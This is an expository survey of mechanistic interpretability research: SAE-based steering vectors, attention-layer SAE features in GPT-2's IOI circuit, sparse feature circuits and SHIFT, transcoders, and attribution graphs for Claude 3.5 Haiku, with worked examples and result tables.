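ACDC and its successors can find the heads that matter for a task, but someone still has to work out what each head contributes. In 2024, Conmy and Nanda co-wrote two studies that looked for this kind of detail by testing what SAE features do inside a model, not just when they are active. The April study tested whether adding a feature to a model's activations changes what the model writes. In June, with Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and Joseph Bloom, they used features to explain a signal in the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had located but not explained.

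### Steering with a single feature

The April study builds on *activation steering*, which takes activations from one prompt and adds them to the model's run on another. Alexander Turner and colleagues had introduced the technique in 2023, using GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. To get angry completions of "I think you're", they ran the model on "Anger" and on "Calm" and added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream before layer 20:

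$$h' = h + c\,(a_{\text{Anger}} - a_{\text{Calm}})$$

Here $h$ is the activation on the prompt to be completed, and the coefficient $c$, which was 10 in the original experiment, sets the strength of the steering. The difference contains everything that distinguishes the two words, not only anger. Conmy and Nanda used an SAE to see what else it contained.

Their SAE had 131,072 features and an L0 of about 60. They acknowledged that it wasn't especially good. Most of its features were dead, and splicing it into the model raised the prediction loss from 2.88 to 3.06. The loss recovered was still about 97.5%, which again makes a residual-stream SAE look better than it is. But poor reconstruction matters little when steering with a single feature, because steering adds only that feature's direction to the model's activations.

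Conmy and Nanda judged each steering vector by the share of completions that contained a word from a target list, such as angry words, and by the model's average loss on ordinary training text while the vector was being added. The loss shows how much the steering damages the model in general. A larger coefficient usually raises both measures, so they compared the trade-off across a range of coefficients rather than at a single setting.

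On the second token of "Anger", the strongest feature accounted for 16% of the total feature strength. The texts that activated it and the words it promoted were clearly about anger. Adding this one feature gave a better trade-off than adding the full original steering vector, so most of that vector was evidently unnecessary.

The word list was a crude measure. It counted one completion as angry because it contained "idiot", although the text went on to describe a package arriving at the writer's house, and it missed another that called the reader a fool and a child. The vector that produced the most angry words was just over 30 times as strong as the feature had been on "Anger". The result shows that the direction can make the model write angrily, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at its normal strength.

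### The wedding vector

A second example from Turner and colleagues was less successful. Their wedding vector is the difference between the activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The first sentence has two fewer tokens, so they padded it with spaces.

After Conmy and Nanda set aside the features that fire on most tokens, nearly all the strongest remaining ones were easy to interpret. Two features for "wedding" or "weddings" had strengths of 63 and 37, and others were for "talk", "about", plurals and words ending in "-ly". But the strongest feature, at 64, responded to the padding spaces. Most of the features concerned individual words, and Conmy and Nanda suspected that such low-level features are less useful for steering than a feature for something broad like anger.

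They then tried several ways of improving the vector:

- Keeping only hand-picked interpretable features from the first sentence made it much worse.
- Passing both sentences through the SAE and subtracting the two reconstructions worked better. The result was clearly worse than the original vector at medium strengths but slightly better at low and high ones.
- Adding three to five strong features from the *second* sentence to the strongest features from the first led to a drastic improvement.
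- Leaving the original vector intact except for two space features made it better than before, and also stopped the model from writing double spaces.

The last edit works by *projecting out* a direction. If $d$ is a feature direction of length 1 and $v$ is the steering vector, the edited vector is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot d)\,d$$

which has no component along $d$. This doesn't need a good reconstruction, because everything the SAE fails to capture stays in $v'$.

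In the third and strangest result, the first few features from the second sentence related to "constantly", which lines up with a padding space in the first sentence. Conmy and Nanda couldn't explain why subtracting these features would make a model write about weddings, and they considered that their measures might be at fault.

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) explains part of the difficulty. The researchers built a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, and ran it through one of the Gemma Scope SAEs. The two strongest features had activations of 95.0 and 36.3. A vector of all zeros gave 89.1 and 35.9 for the same two features, so the SAE's output mostly reflected its own encoder biases. Ordinary activations contain a large constant part, which those biases cancel. Subtracting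 one prompt's activations from another's removes the constant part, but the biases remain.

Conmy and Nanda avoided this problem in their wedding reconstruction by passing each sentence through the SAE before subtracting, which is also the remedy Mayne and colleagues propose. The second problem Mayne and colleagues describe is more relevant to the hand-picked vector. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on the first prompt and 4 on the second. Its strength in the difference should be −3, but SAE feature strengths can't be negative, so the SAE gives zero instead. In the corrigibility example, 51.2% of the features that activated on either kind of prompt were stronger on the negative prompts.

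A missing negative feature can also cause the SAE to wrongly report a different feature as positive. In the same example, one feature's direction had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with another's, so a push of −3 along the first looks like a push of about +2.5 along the second. The SAE reported the second feature as active, although that feature rarely activated on either kind of prompt. The hand-picked wedding vector used only features from the first sentence, so it had no negative features. This could explain why adding some from the second sentence helped so much, but not why "constantly" mattered.

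Later work built on both of the study's successes. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) generalises the removal of the space features. It subtracts seemingly irrelevant features from a steering vector and adds relevant ones that the vector lacks. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) estimates how any steering vector will change the model's SAE features, then builds one that raises the target feature with few side effects.

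Conmy and Nanda compared their features only with other steering vectors, not with prompting. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that when researchers use datasets to label SAE features, the features steer much better than earlier tests had suggested, but still not quite as well as a prompt. The April results were also preliminary. Google DeepMind released them in a collection of short reports that had not met the team's standard for a paper, and warned that some would probably turn out to be wrong.

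### Features for attention layers

Steering tests whether a feature can change the output, but finding out how a model computes something also requires knowing where the feature comes from. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, made this easier by training their SAEs in an unusual place, just before the final matrix in each attention layer. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces a vector of 64 numbers, and this matrix mixes the vectors into the layer's output. The researchers trained on the 12 vectors laid end to end.

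Every feature direction $d_i$ therefore splits into 12 pieces, one for each head. The length of a piece indicates how much that head contributes, and the share of head $k$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

If three pieces have lengths of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 and the rest are zero, the first head's share is 60%. This share describes the feature in general. For a particular input, the researchers instead split the encoder's output before the bias and ReLU. That value is a dot product with the 12 vectors, so it equals the sum of 12 separate contributions. They call this method *direct feature attribution*.

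They trained an SAE for each layer of GPT-2 small, one layer of a two-layer model, and one layer of Gemma 2B. In GPT-2 small, L0 ranged from 3 to 21, and the SAEs recovered between 76% and 99% of the loss. Two of the researchers rated 30 random live features per layer and judged 80% of them interpretable on average. Because these samples are small, the figures for individual layers are imprecise. For example, the 60% for layer 8 has a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 77%.

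Many of the features perform *induction*, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "black" and "board" occur together and "black" comes up again, induction predicts "board". The researchers studied a feature for exactly this case in the two-layer model:

- It stayed off when the model expected "board" for other reasons, as after "ran her fingernails on a chalk".
- In a million tokens, it missed 68 cases that fitted the pattern, but in those cases "board" was clearly not the word to predict.
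- When they disabled it, 82% of the resulting increase in loss came from places where "board" was the right next token.
- A single induction head accounted for 94% of the variation in its strength.

This account covers what activates the feature, which head produces it and what it does to the output, so it is much more convincing than a label based on top examples. It also suggests a problem of scale. About 450 other features passed an automated test for the same behaviour with other tokens. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens might need 50,000 features for induction alone, but this SAE had only 16,384.

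Krzyzanowski also looked at the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. The figure depends on what counts as one task, as it does for neurons. All ten features of one head tracked the context of a passage, but the researchers classified the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated. They confirmed the finding for head 10.2 without SAEs. Its features suggested that it copies digits and completes web addresses, and disabling it hurt performance on both tasks more than disabling any other head in its layer.

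The features also revealed a difference between two induction heads that had seemed redundant. Head 5.1's features mostly responded when at least two tokens in a row had repeated, while one was enough for head 5.5. The researchers tested this on real text by replacing one of two repeated tokens, leaving a single match. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's still averaged 0.43.

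### The signal in the word "and"

Head 5.5 is also part of the IOI circuit, where induction heads and duplicate token heads detect the repeated name at the second "John". The *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) carry this signal to the last token, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John".

Wang and colleagues found that these heads send two signals. The token signal identifies the repeated name, and the position signal identifies where it first occurred. The position signal matters more, with a weight of 2.31 in predicting the logit difference, compared with 0.99 for the token signal, in the regression that Mueller and colleagues cite from this work. When Wang and colleagues patched the induction and duplicate token heads with outputs from prompts with a different position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads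 directly. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8% of that effect.

But "position" could mean many things, such as the second word of the text, ten words back or the first of two names. Wang and colleagues did not work out which one the heads use.

Kissane and colleagues looked for the answer in the layer 5 SAE. Across 100 prompts, hundreds of its features activated on the second "John". The researchers set each one to zero in turn, and only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average. Removing the error term had little effect, so the SAE had captured most of what mattered at this point in the circuit. All three features respond to repeated tokens. Two activate if the token first appeared before "and", as in "John and Mary", and the third activates if it first appeared after "and", as in "Mary and John". Features in layers 3 and 6 follow a similar pattern.

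This suggested that the position signal depends on which side of "and" the repeated name was on. The researchers tested this without SAEs by patching the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". They scored a patch 100% if the logit difference stayed the same and 0% if the patch did as much damage as replacing the outputs with zeros.

The first test used activations from a prompt with different names, extra text at the start and more text between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The model kept 93% of the logit difference even though only the name's place relative to "and" and the order of the names had stayed much the same. This rules out absolute position and distance, but not "first name or second name". The second test therefore used an otherwise identical prompt with another word or a comma in place of "and".

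| Change in the prompt that supplied the activations | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| New names, extra text before and between them | 93% |
| "and" becomes "plus" | 67.8% |
| "and" becomes "with" | 46.9% |
| "and" becomes "alongside" | 43.6% |
| "and" becomes a comma | 34.5% |
| "and" becomes "besides" | 33.2% |
| "and" becomes "including" | 28.9% |

Changing this one word did far more damage than all the other changes together, which is strong evidence that "and" matters. The table doesn't quite support the further claim by Kissane and colleagues that the signal depends *solely* on "and", since the model kept 29% to 68% of the logit difference without it. "Plus" may be the best replacement because the model treats it as a similar connecting word. The related feature in layer 3 also responds to names followed by "or", and its top examples include "&" and a slash.

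In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), Ge, Zhu and colleagues independently found features related to "and" in the same task. They compared the two orders of the names and found that the model used the same heads for both but completely different features. When "Mary" comes second, the name movers locate it through a feature that marks it as following "and", but when it comes first, the model relies on a feature for the text's likely main topic. Ge and colleagues call their interpretation, which comes from tracing individual prompts, non-rigorous. The causal evidence comes from Kissane and colleagues' patching tests.

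### How the signal directs attention

Kissane and colleagues also followed the signal one step further, to the point where it changes what a name mover attends to. An attention score compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from an earlier one. The route they studied runs from the layer 5 attention output, $x_{\mathrm{attn}}$, through S-inhibition head 8.6 and into the query of name mover 9.9. The key comes from the residual stream at an earlier name, $x_{\mathrm{resid}}$. Leaving out rescaling, this route contributes

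$$s = x_{\mathrm{attn}}\, W_{OV}^{8.6}\, W_{QK}^{9.9}\, x_{\mathrm{resid}}^{\top}$$

to the score. The first matrix describes what head 8.6 passes on, and the second describes how head 9.9 matches queries with keys. Because everything here is multiplication, the researchers could replace each activation with its SAE features and error term and multiply out the result. The score becomes a sum over pairs, with one feature from the query side and one from the key side in each.

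Just eight pairs explained 62% of the variance over 100 prompts. They combine four layer 5 features, including the three from the earlier experiment, with two residual-stream features for names that follow "and". All the pairs with an error term explained only about 15%. The effect on the name after "and" depends on the order of the names:

| Prompt | Name after "and" | Effect on attention to that name |
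|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John … John gave milk to" | John, the wrong answer | Lower |
| "John and Mary … John gave milk to" | Mary, the right answer | Higher |

In the first case, the S-inhibition head directs attention away from the subject, as its name suggests. In the second, it directs attention towards the right answer, which Wang and colleagues had not described. An analysis of whole heads can easily miss this, because the same head is active in both cases and both effects lead to "Mary".

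The 62% applies to the raw score along one route between two heads, not to the attention itself, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) accounts for this in a later version of the idea by computing raw scores for every pair of features directly from the weights, then converting them into the share of attention that each feature would give to the others.

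### Recursive direct feature attribution

To trace features on any prompt, Kissane and colleagues applied direct feature attribution repeatedly, and released an online tool that does this for GPT-2 small. The method holds attention weights and rescaling factors at the values they had on the prompt. The output of an attention layer is then a weighted sum of its inputs, so a feature's reading splits exactly into contributions. *Recursive direct feature attribution* works as follows:

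1. Choose an attention feature that is active at some token.
2. Split its reading by source position, to see which earlier tokens supplied the information.
3. At one of those tokens, split the contribution into the residual-stream features that were present there.
4. Pick one of these features and split its reading into contributions from the embeddings and from each earlier attention and MLP layer.
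5. Split an earlier attention layer's contribution into that layer's own SAE features.
6. Choose one of those features and start again from step 2.

One of their examples is "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", where the next word should be "he". An attention feature in layer 10 promotes "he" and "his" at the last token. Its largest contribution, 0.52, comes from "is", while only 0.11 comes from "Dave". A residual-stream feature on "is" marks tokens that follow a name. Part of this feature comes from attention layer 2, where the top SAE feature is active on tokens that follow "Dave". So the model appears to copy information about Dave to "is" and then from "is" to the last token.

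This explanation is plausible, but it covers only one branch at each step. At "is", the error term contributed 0.13, more than any feature, and the feature the researchers followed contributed 0.06. The largest contribution to that feature, 3.14, came from the layer 5 MLP. The researchers instead followed the contribution of 2.61 from attention layer 2, because the tool can't follow the MLP branch.

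It stops at MLPs because their output isn't a sum of separate contributions from their inputs. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ and both inputs are 1. The output is 1, but either input alone would give 0, so there is no unique way to divide the credit. Freezing doesn't help as it does with attention, because MLPs have no attention weights to hold fixed. Ge and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing MLPs with transcoders, an approach that Nanda also worked on in 2024.

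Freezing the attention weights also limits the method, which can show what a head copied from "is" but not why the head attended to "is". Explaining that requires a query-key analysis like the one for heads 8.6 and 9.9.

### Why this was not yet an automatic search

Before analysing the IOI circuit, Kissane and colleagues checked whether their SAEs preserved the model's ability to do the task. They replaced one layer's attention output at a time with its reconstruction. The logit difference stayed about the same in layers 1 to 6 and fell noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. In later layers it rose, but the KL divergence was high, so the SAEs were probably damaging the model there too. The researchers suspect that these late SAEs lack features for the heads that work against the right answer.

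The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and the name movers are in layers 9 to 11. Kissane and colleagues couldn't build a circuit entirely from features because it would have had to pass through the layers where the SAEs failed. In their query-key analysis, they avoided this problem by using the weights of heads 8.6 and 9.9 directly. They suggest that the middle layers need general features, such as "this token is a repeat", while the late layers need a separate feature for each name. Individual names are rare, so an SAE has few examples to learn from.

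The work still gave circuit discovery smaller parts to search over. Head 5.5 contributes most of the strength of all three layer 5 features, so an algorithm that searches for heads, such as ACDC, would return the same head whichever side of "and" the name was on. The features show that the head's output differs between the two cases. The patching tests also provided a way to confirm such a finding without assuming the SAE is right, which is valuable because partly random SAEs can score well.

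But people made most of the important choices. The closest thing to a search was the test that disabled features one by one in layers 3, 5 and 6. The researchers knew which layers and token to examine because Wang and colleagues had already mapped the circuit. The tracing tool calculates contributions automatically, but in these examples a person decided which to follow. Neither study included an algorithm like ACDC that starts from a whole model and returns a circuit of features.

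## How circuits are built from features instead of heads and layers

Kissane and colleagues chose by hand which features to follow, but an automated method for finding whole circuits of features already existed. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) estimates how much each SAE feature affects the output and keeps the features whose effect is above a threshold. This is similar to attribution patching on heads, but with much smaller components. MLP layers remain difficult because an SAE describes a layer's input and output but not how the layer turns one into the other. Later methods therefore replace MLPs with *transcoders*, sparse networks trained to imitate them, and use these to draw *attribution graphs*, which map how the features active on one prompt contribute to one another and to the output.

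### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues treat the SAEs as part of the language model. Rewriting each activation as features plus an error term leaves the model's output unchanged. Each node in their graph is either a feature at one token position or the whole error term there. For Pythia-70M, they trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the embeddings and on every attention layer, MLP layer and residual stream. For Gemma 2 2B, they used the Gemma Scope SAEs. The search has four steps:

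1. Run the model on two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and save all the feature strengths and errors. The metric here is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".
2. Estimate how much the metric would change if one node took its value from the other prompt.
3. Average the estimates over many pairs of prompts and keep the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold.
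4. Estimate the effects of the connections between these nodes in a similar way, and apply a second threshold.

Plain attribution patching estimated the effects of most nodes well but underestimated the effects of nodes in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. The researchers therefore used integrated gradients with ten points. When a task had no natural second prompt, they estimated the effect of setting each node to zero.

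They tested the method on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. To score a circuit, they set every node outside it to that node's average value and measured how much of the model's preference survived. About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma 2 2B. When they ran the same search on neurons, explaining half the behaviour took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma.

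The comparison overstates the advantage of features because an error node counts as a single node, just like a neuron, even though it is a full activation vector (512 numbers in Pythia-70M). A worse SAE, which leaves more in its error terms, could also appear to give a smaller circuit. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Leaving out the attention and MLP errors did moderate damage, but leaving out the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how much any circuit could explain. They also scored only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because the early features respond to particular words and the test prompts used different words.

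The reverse test supports features more clearly. Removing a few nodes from the feature circuit destroyed the model's performance on the task, even with all the SAE errors left in place. Getting the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

To get readable circuits, the researchers raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. These circuits explain only about a fifth of the behaviour (0.21, where the full model scores 1), but they suggest a sensible algorithm. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others mark the beginning and end of the clause that interrupts the sentence and help carry the subject's number to the end of that clause, where further features promote the matching verb form. Gemma also has features that track the number of a phrase's main noun and stay active until the phrase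 ends. Both models handle an interrupting phrase such as "near the cars" in much the same way.

Researchers don't have to choose the behaviour in advance either. Marks and colleagues grouped Pythia-70M's next-token predictions on a large body of text into thousands of clusters and computed a circuit for each. In one cluster, the model continues a sequence such as "Step 1 … Step 2 … Step 3 … Step". Its circuit combines features that detect that "3" followed the previous "Step" and copy the 3 forward with features that promote the successor of a number. The thousands of circuits show that the search scales, but not how many of them are right, and the researchers call evaluating them an open problem.

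### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used their circuits in a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which addresses classifiers that learn the wrong cue. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and nothing in the labels indicated that profession was the intended cue.

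SHIFT computes a feature circuit for the classifier, and a person reads through the features and removes those that look irrelevant to the task. The researchers removed 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit, including ones that promote female-associated words, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit. They then retrained the final layer of the classifier on the same biased data. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, a gender match of 50% means that the answers no longer correlate with gender, and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

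| Classifier | Correct profession, Pythia | Correct profession, Gemma | Matches gender, Pythia | Matches gender, Gemma | Worst group, Pythia | Worst group, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Neurons most tied to gender removed | 75.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
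| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 90.2% | 60.1% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, even though it never saw a label separating gender from profession. The neuron baseline had an unfair advantage, since the researchers used the balanced labels to pick its neurons, but it still did badly because those neurons also carried information about profession. On Gemma, SHIFT needed retraining to beat the concept bottleneck, an older approach that classifies a text only by its similarity to a set of named concepts.

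SHIFT depends on a person recognising the unwanted cue. Gender is easy to spot in a list of features, but a subtler cue might not be. SHIFT also uses the circuit only as a ranked list of features, so its success supports the node scores but provides no evidence about the connections between nodes.

### Finding heads with feature codes

O'Neill and Bui use an SAE to find a circuit of attention heads without patching. For each task, they write 250 prompts that the model can complete correctly and 250 similar ones that have no correct completion. They train an SAE with only 200 features on the outputs of all the heads for ten of these prompts, and keep the rest for evaluation. For each prompt and head, they record only the index of the strongest feature, which they call a *code*.

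A head that takes part in the task should produce some codes on the good prompts that it never produces on the bad ones. If a head produces codes 12 and 40 on the good prompts and 12 and 71 on the bad ones, one of its three codes is unique to the good prompts, so it scores one-third. The method rescales the scores across all heads and keeps the heads that score above a threshold. A second version counts pairs of codes that occur together in two heads.

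The method recovered the hand-made circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and the Python documentation task better than ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP, except that ACDC did better on the documentation task when scored by connections. The whole process took under 15 seconds on GPT-2 small. For IOI, it found the heads that lower the score of the right name, which ACDC had missed at its usual threshold. The method's 40-head IOI circuit had a logit difference of 3.62, close to the full model's 3.55, while the 26-head hand-made circuit had one of 4.11.

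This method is fast and needs no metric, but writing suitable bad prompts takes some care, and its output is still a list of heads. O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that the codes may be hard to interpret. The method also averages over token positions, so it can't show where in a prompt a head is active.

### Transcoders

Neither approach shows how an MLP turns one set of features into another. The direction of an SAE feature is usually a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and a later feature may depend on thousands of them. Suppose one of these neurons computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z + c - 3)$, where $z$ is the strength of an earlier feature and $c$ comes from the rest of the text. If $z$ and $c$ are both 2, the neuron is on and its output rises one for one with $z$. If $c$ is 0, the neuron is off and a small change in $z$ has no effect. A method that multiplies the feature's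 strength by the slope would attribute 2 to the feature in the first text and 0 in the second, although the feature is equally strong in both.

A connection between features measured on one text may not hold on another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. Patching on a single text can show that this happens in that text, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

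Their solution is to train a sparse network to do the MLP's job. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as a standard SAE, but it takes the MLP's *input* and has to predict the MLP's *output*:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Here $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Each feature now has two directions with clear roles. The encoder direction, $u_i$, determines what activates the feature, and the decoder direction, $d_i$, is what the feature adds to the residual stream. Because every layer's output simply adds to the stream, feature $i$ in an earlier layer contributes

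$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot u_j)$$

to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer at the same token, leaving out rescaling. The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every text. Only $z_i$ changes.

For example, suppose the dot product connecting the two features is 0.5 in two texts, and everything else that feeds feature $j$, including its bias, adds up to −1.2 in both. In the first text, feature $i$ has strength 4 and contributes 2, so feature $j$ is active at 0.8. In the second, feature $i$ has strength 1 and contributes only 0.5, so the total is below zero and feature $j$ stays off.

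When information arrives from another token, the researchers include the attention head it passes through, multiplying the contribution by the head's weights and by how much the head attends to that token. To find a circuit, they start from one feature, list its largest contributors, keep the top few, and repeat this for each of those. They then merge the strongest paths into one graph.

Researchers can also interpret a feature from the weights alone, without example texts. Multiplying the feature's encoder direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary shows which tokens would directly activate it most strongly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames.

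Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random transcoder features from Pythia-410M with 50 from an SAE trained on the same MLP's input, and judged them blind. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to mean much. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active features. That comparison was slightly biased towards transcoders, because the researchers tuned the learning rate for transcoders and used the same rate for SAEs.

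### Replacing every MLP at once

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept tends to appear repeatedly. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose graph contained a chain of seven consecutive features that all meant Copenhagen. If the dictionary lacks one of the features in such a chain, the path can't be traced past that point.

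Their *cross-layer transcoder* lets a feature write to the output of its own layer's MLP and of every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features in layer $\ell'$, then the prediction for the MLP output in layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

with a separate decoder matrix for each pair of layers. One feature in the first layer could then stand in for the whole Copenhagen chain. On a similar prompt, the average path from the input to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Shorter paths are easier to read, but the model itself may really go through all the steps. In the Copenhagen example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other from layer to layer, and this disappears from the cross-layer version.

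Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. With its largest transcoder, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, and the original got them right with less than 80% confidence. Still, the replacement disagrees with the original too often to explain it.

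For each prompt they study, the researchers build a *local replacement model*. They add back the error at every layer and token, and fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values in the original model. The local replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly because it is built to do so, so the match isn't evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

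### Attribution graphs

Once the attention weights and rescaling factors are fixed, the only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model is each feature's own threshold. The contributions between features are therefore exact sums and products, and the researchers draw them as a graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the most likely next tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

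$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every direct route from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream and through attention heads. Suppose $s$ is active at 3 and writes to three layers before $t$, and what it writes there matches the encoder direction of $t$ by 0.2, 0.1 and −0.05. The weight is 0.25 and the edge is 0.75. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, so nothing is missing from the sum, although part of it may come from errors, which nobody can interpret. One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into one node.

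Such graphs are enormous. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has about 235 active features per token, so a prompt of 20 tokens gives some 4,700 feature nodes and potentially millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these shares, the total influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

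$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If a "Texas" feature supplies 60% of the input to the answer, and "Dallas" supplies half of the input to "Texas", then "Dallas" has an influence of 0.3 on the answer through "Texas". By default, the method keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the answer, then keeps the edges among those nodes that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This leaves roughly 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

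Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to an error. The *completeness score* gives partial credit by measuring the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from errors. On one prompt, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Pruning lowers both scores because the removed nodes count as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, the default pruning settings left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while looser settings left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

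Even 55 nodes are a lot to take in, so people group features with similar roles into *supernodes*. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. The simple diagrams in their papers therefore depend partly on the judgment of the person who drew them.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

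In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together these activate features that promote "Austin". A shortcut that doesn't pass through "Texas" also contributes.

Lindsey and colleagues checked the middle step in the original model. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the features that promote capitals made it write something that wasn't a capital. This pattern would be hard to get if the model had only memorised the answer.

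Examples like this come from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Weights that hold on every prompt

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, but transcoders were supposed to reveal connections that hold on all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these connections hard to use. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so every pair has a connection weight, even if the two features are never active together. For one feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections led to unrelated concepts. Weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together made the list much more sensible, but the ranking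 then depended heavily on those statistics and less on the weights.

The weights were more useful when the researchers looked only at features active on addition problems. For "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one group of features to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit. The second group includes a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which promotes sums that end in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the last place.

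The model needs intermediate features like these because a feature computed directly from the two numbers can't be active for all sums of 5 and nothing else. Such a feature's input is a sum of contributions from each number, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the feature has a threshold of zero and is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, that total is positive, so the feature must also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4.

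### Explaining where attention goes

Attribution graphs, like Kissane and colleagues' tracing tool, hold the attention weights fixed, so they can't show why a head attended where it did. Sometimes this is the main thing that needs explaining. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that name.

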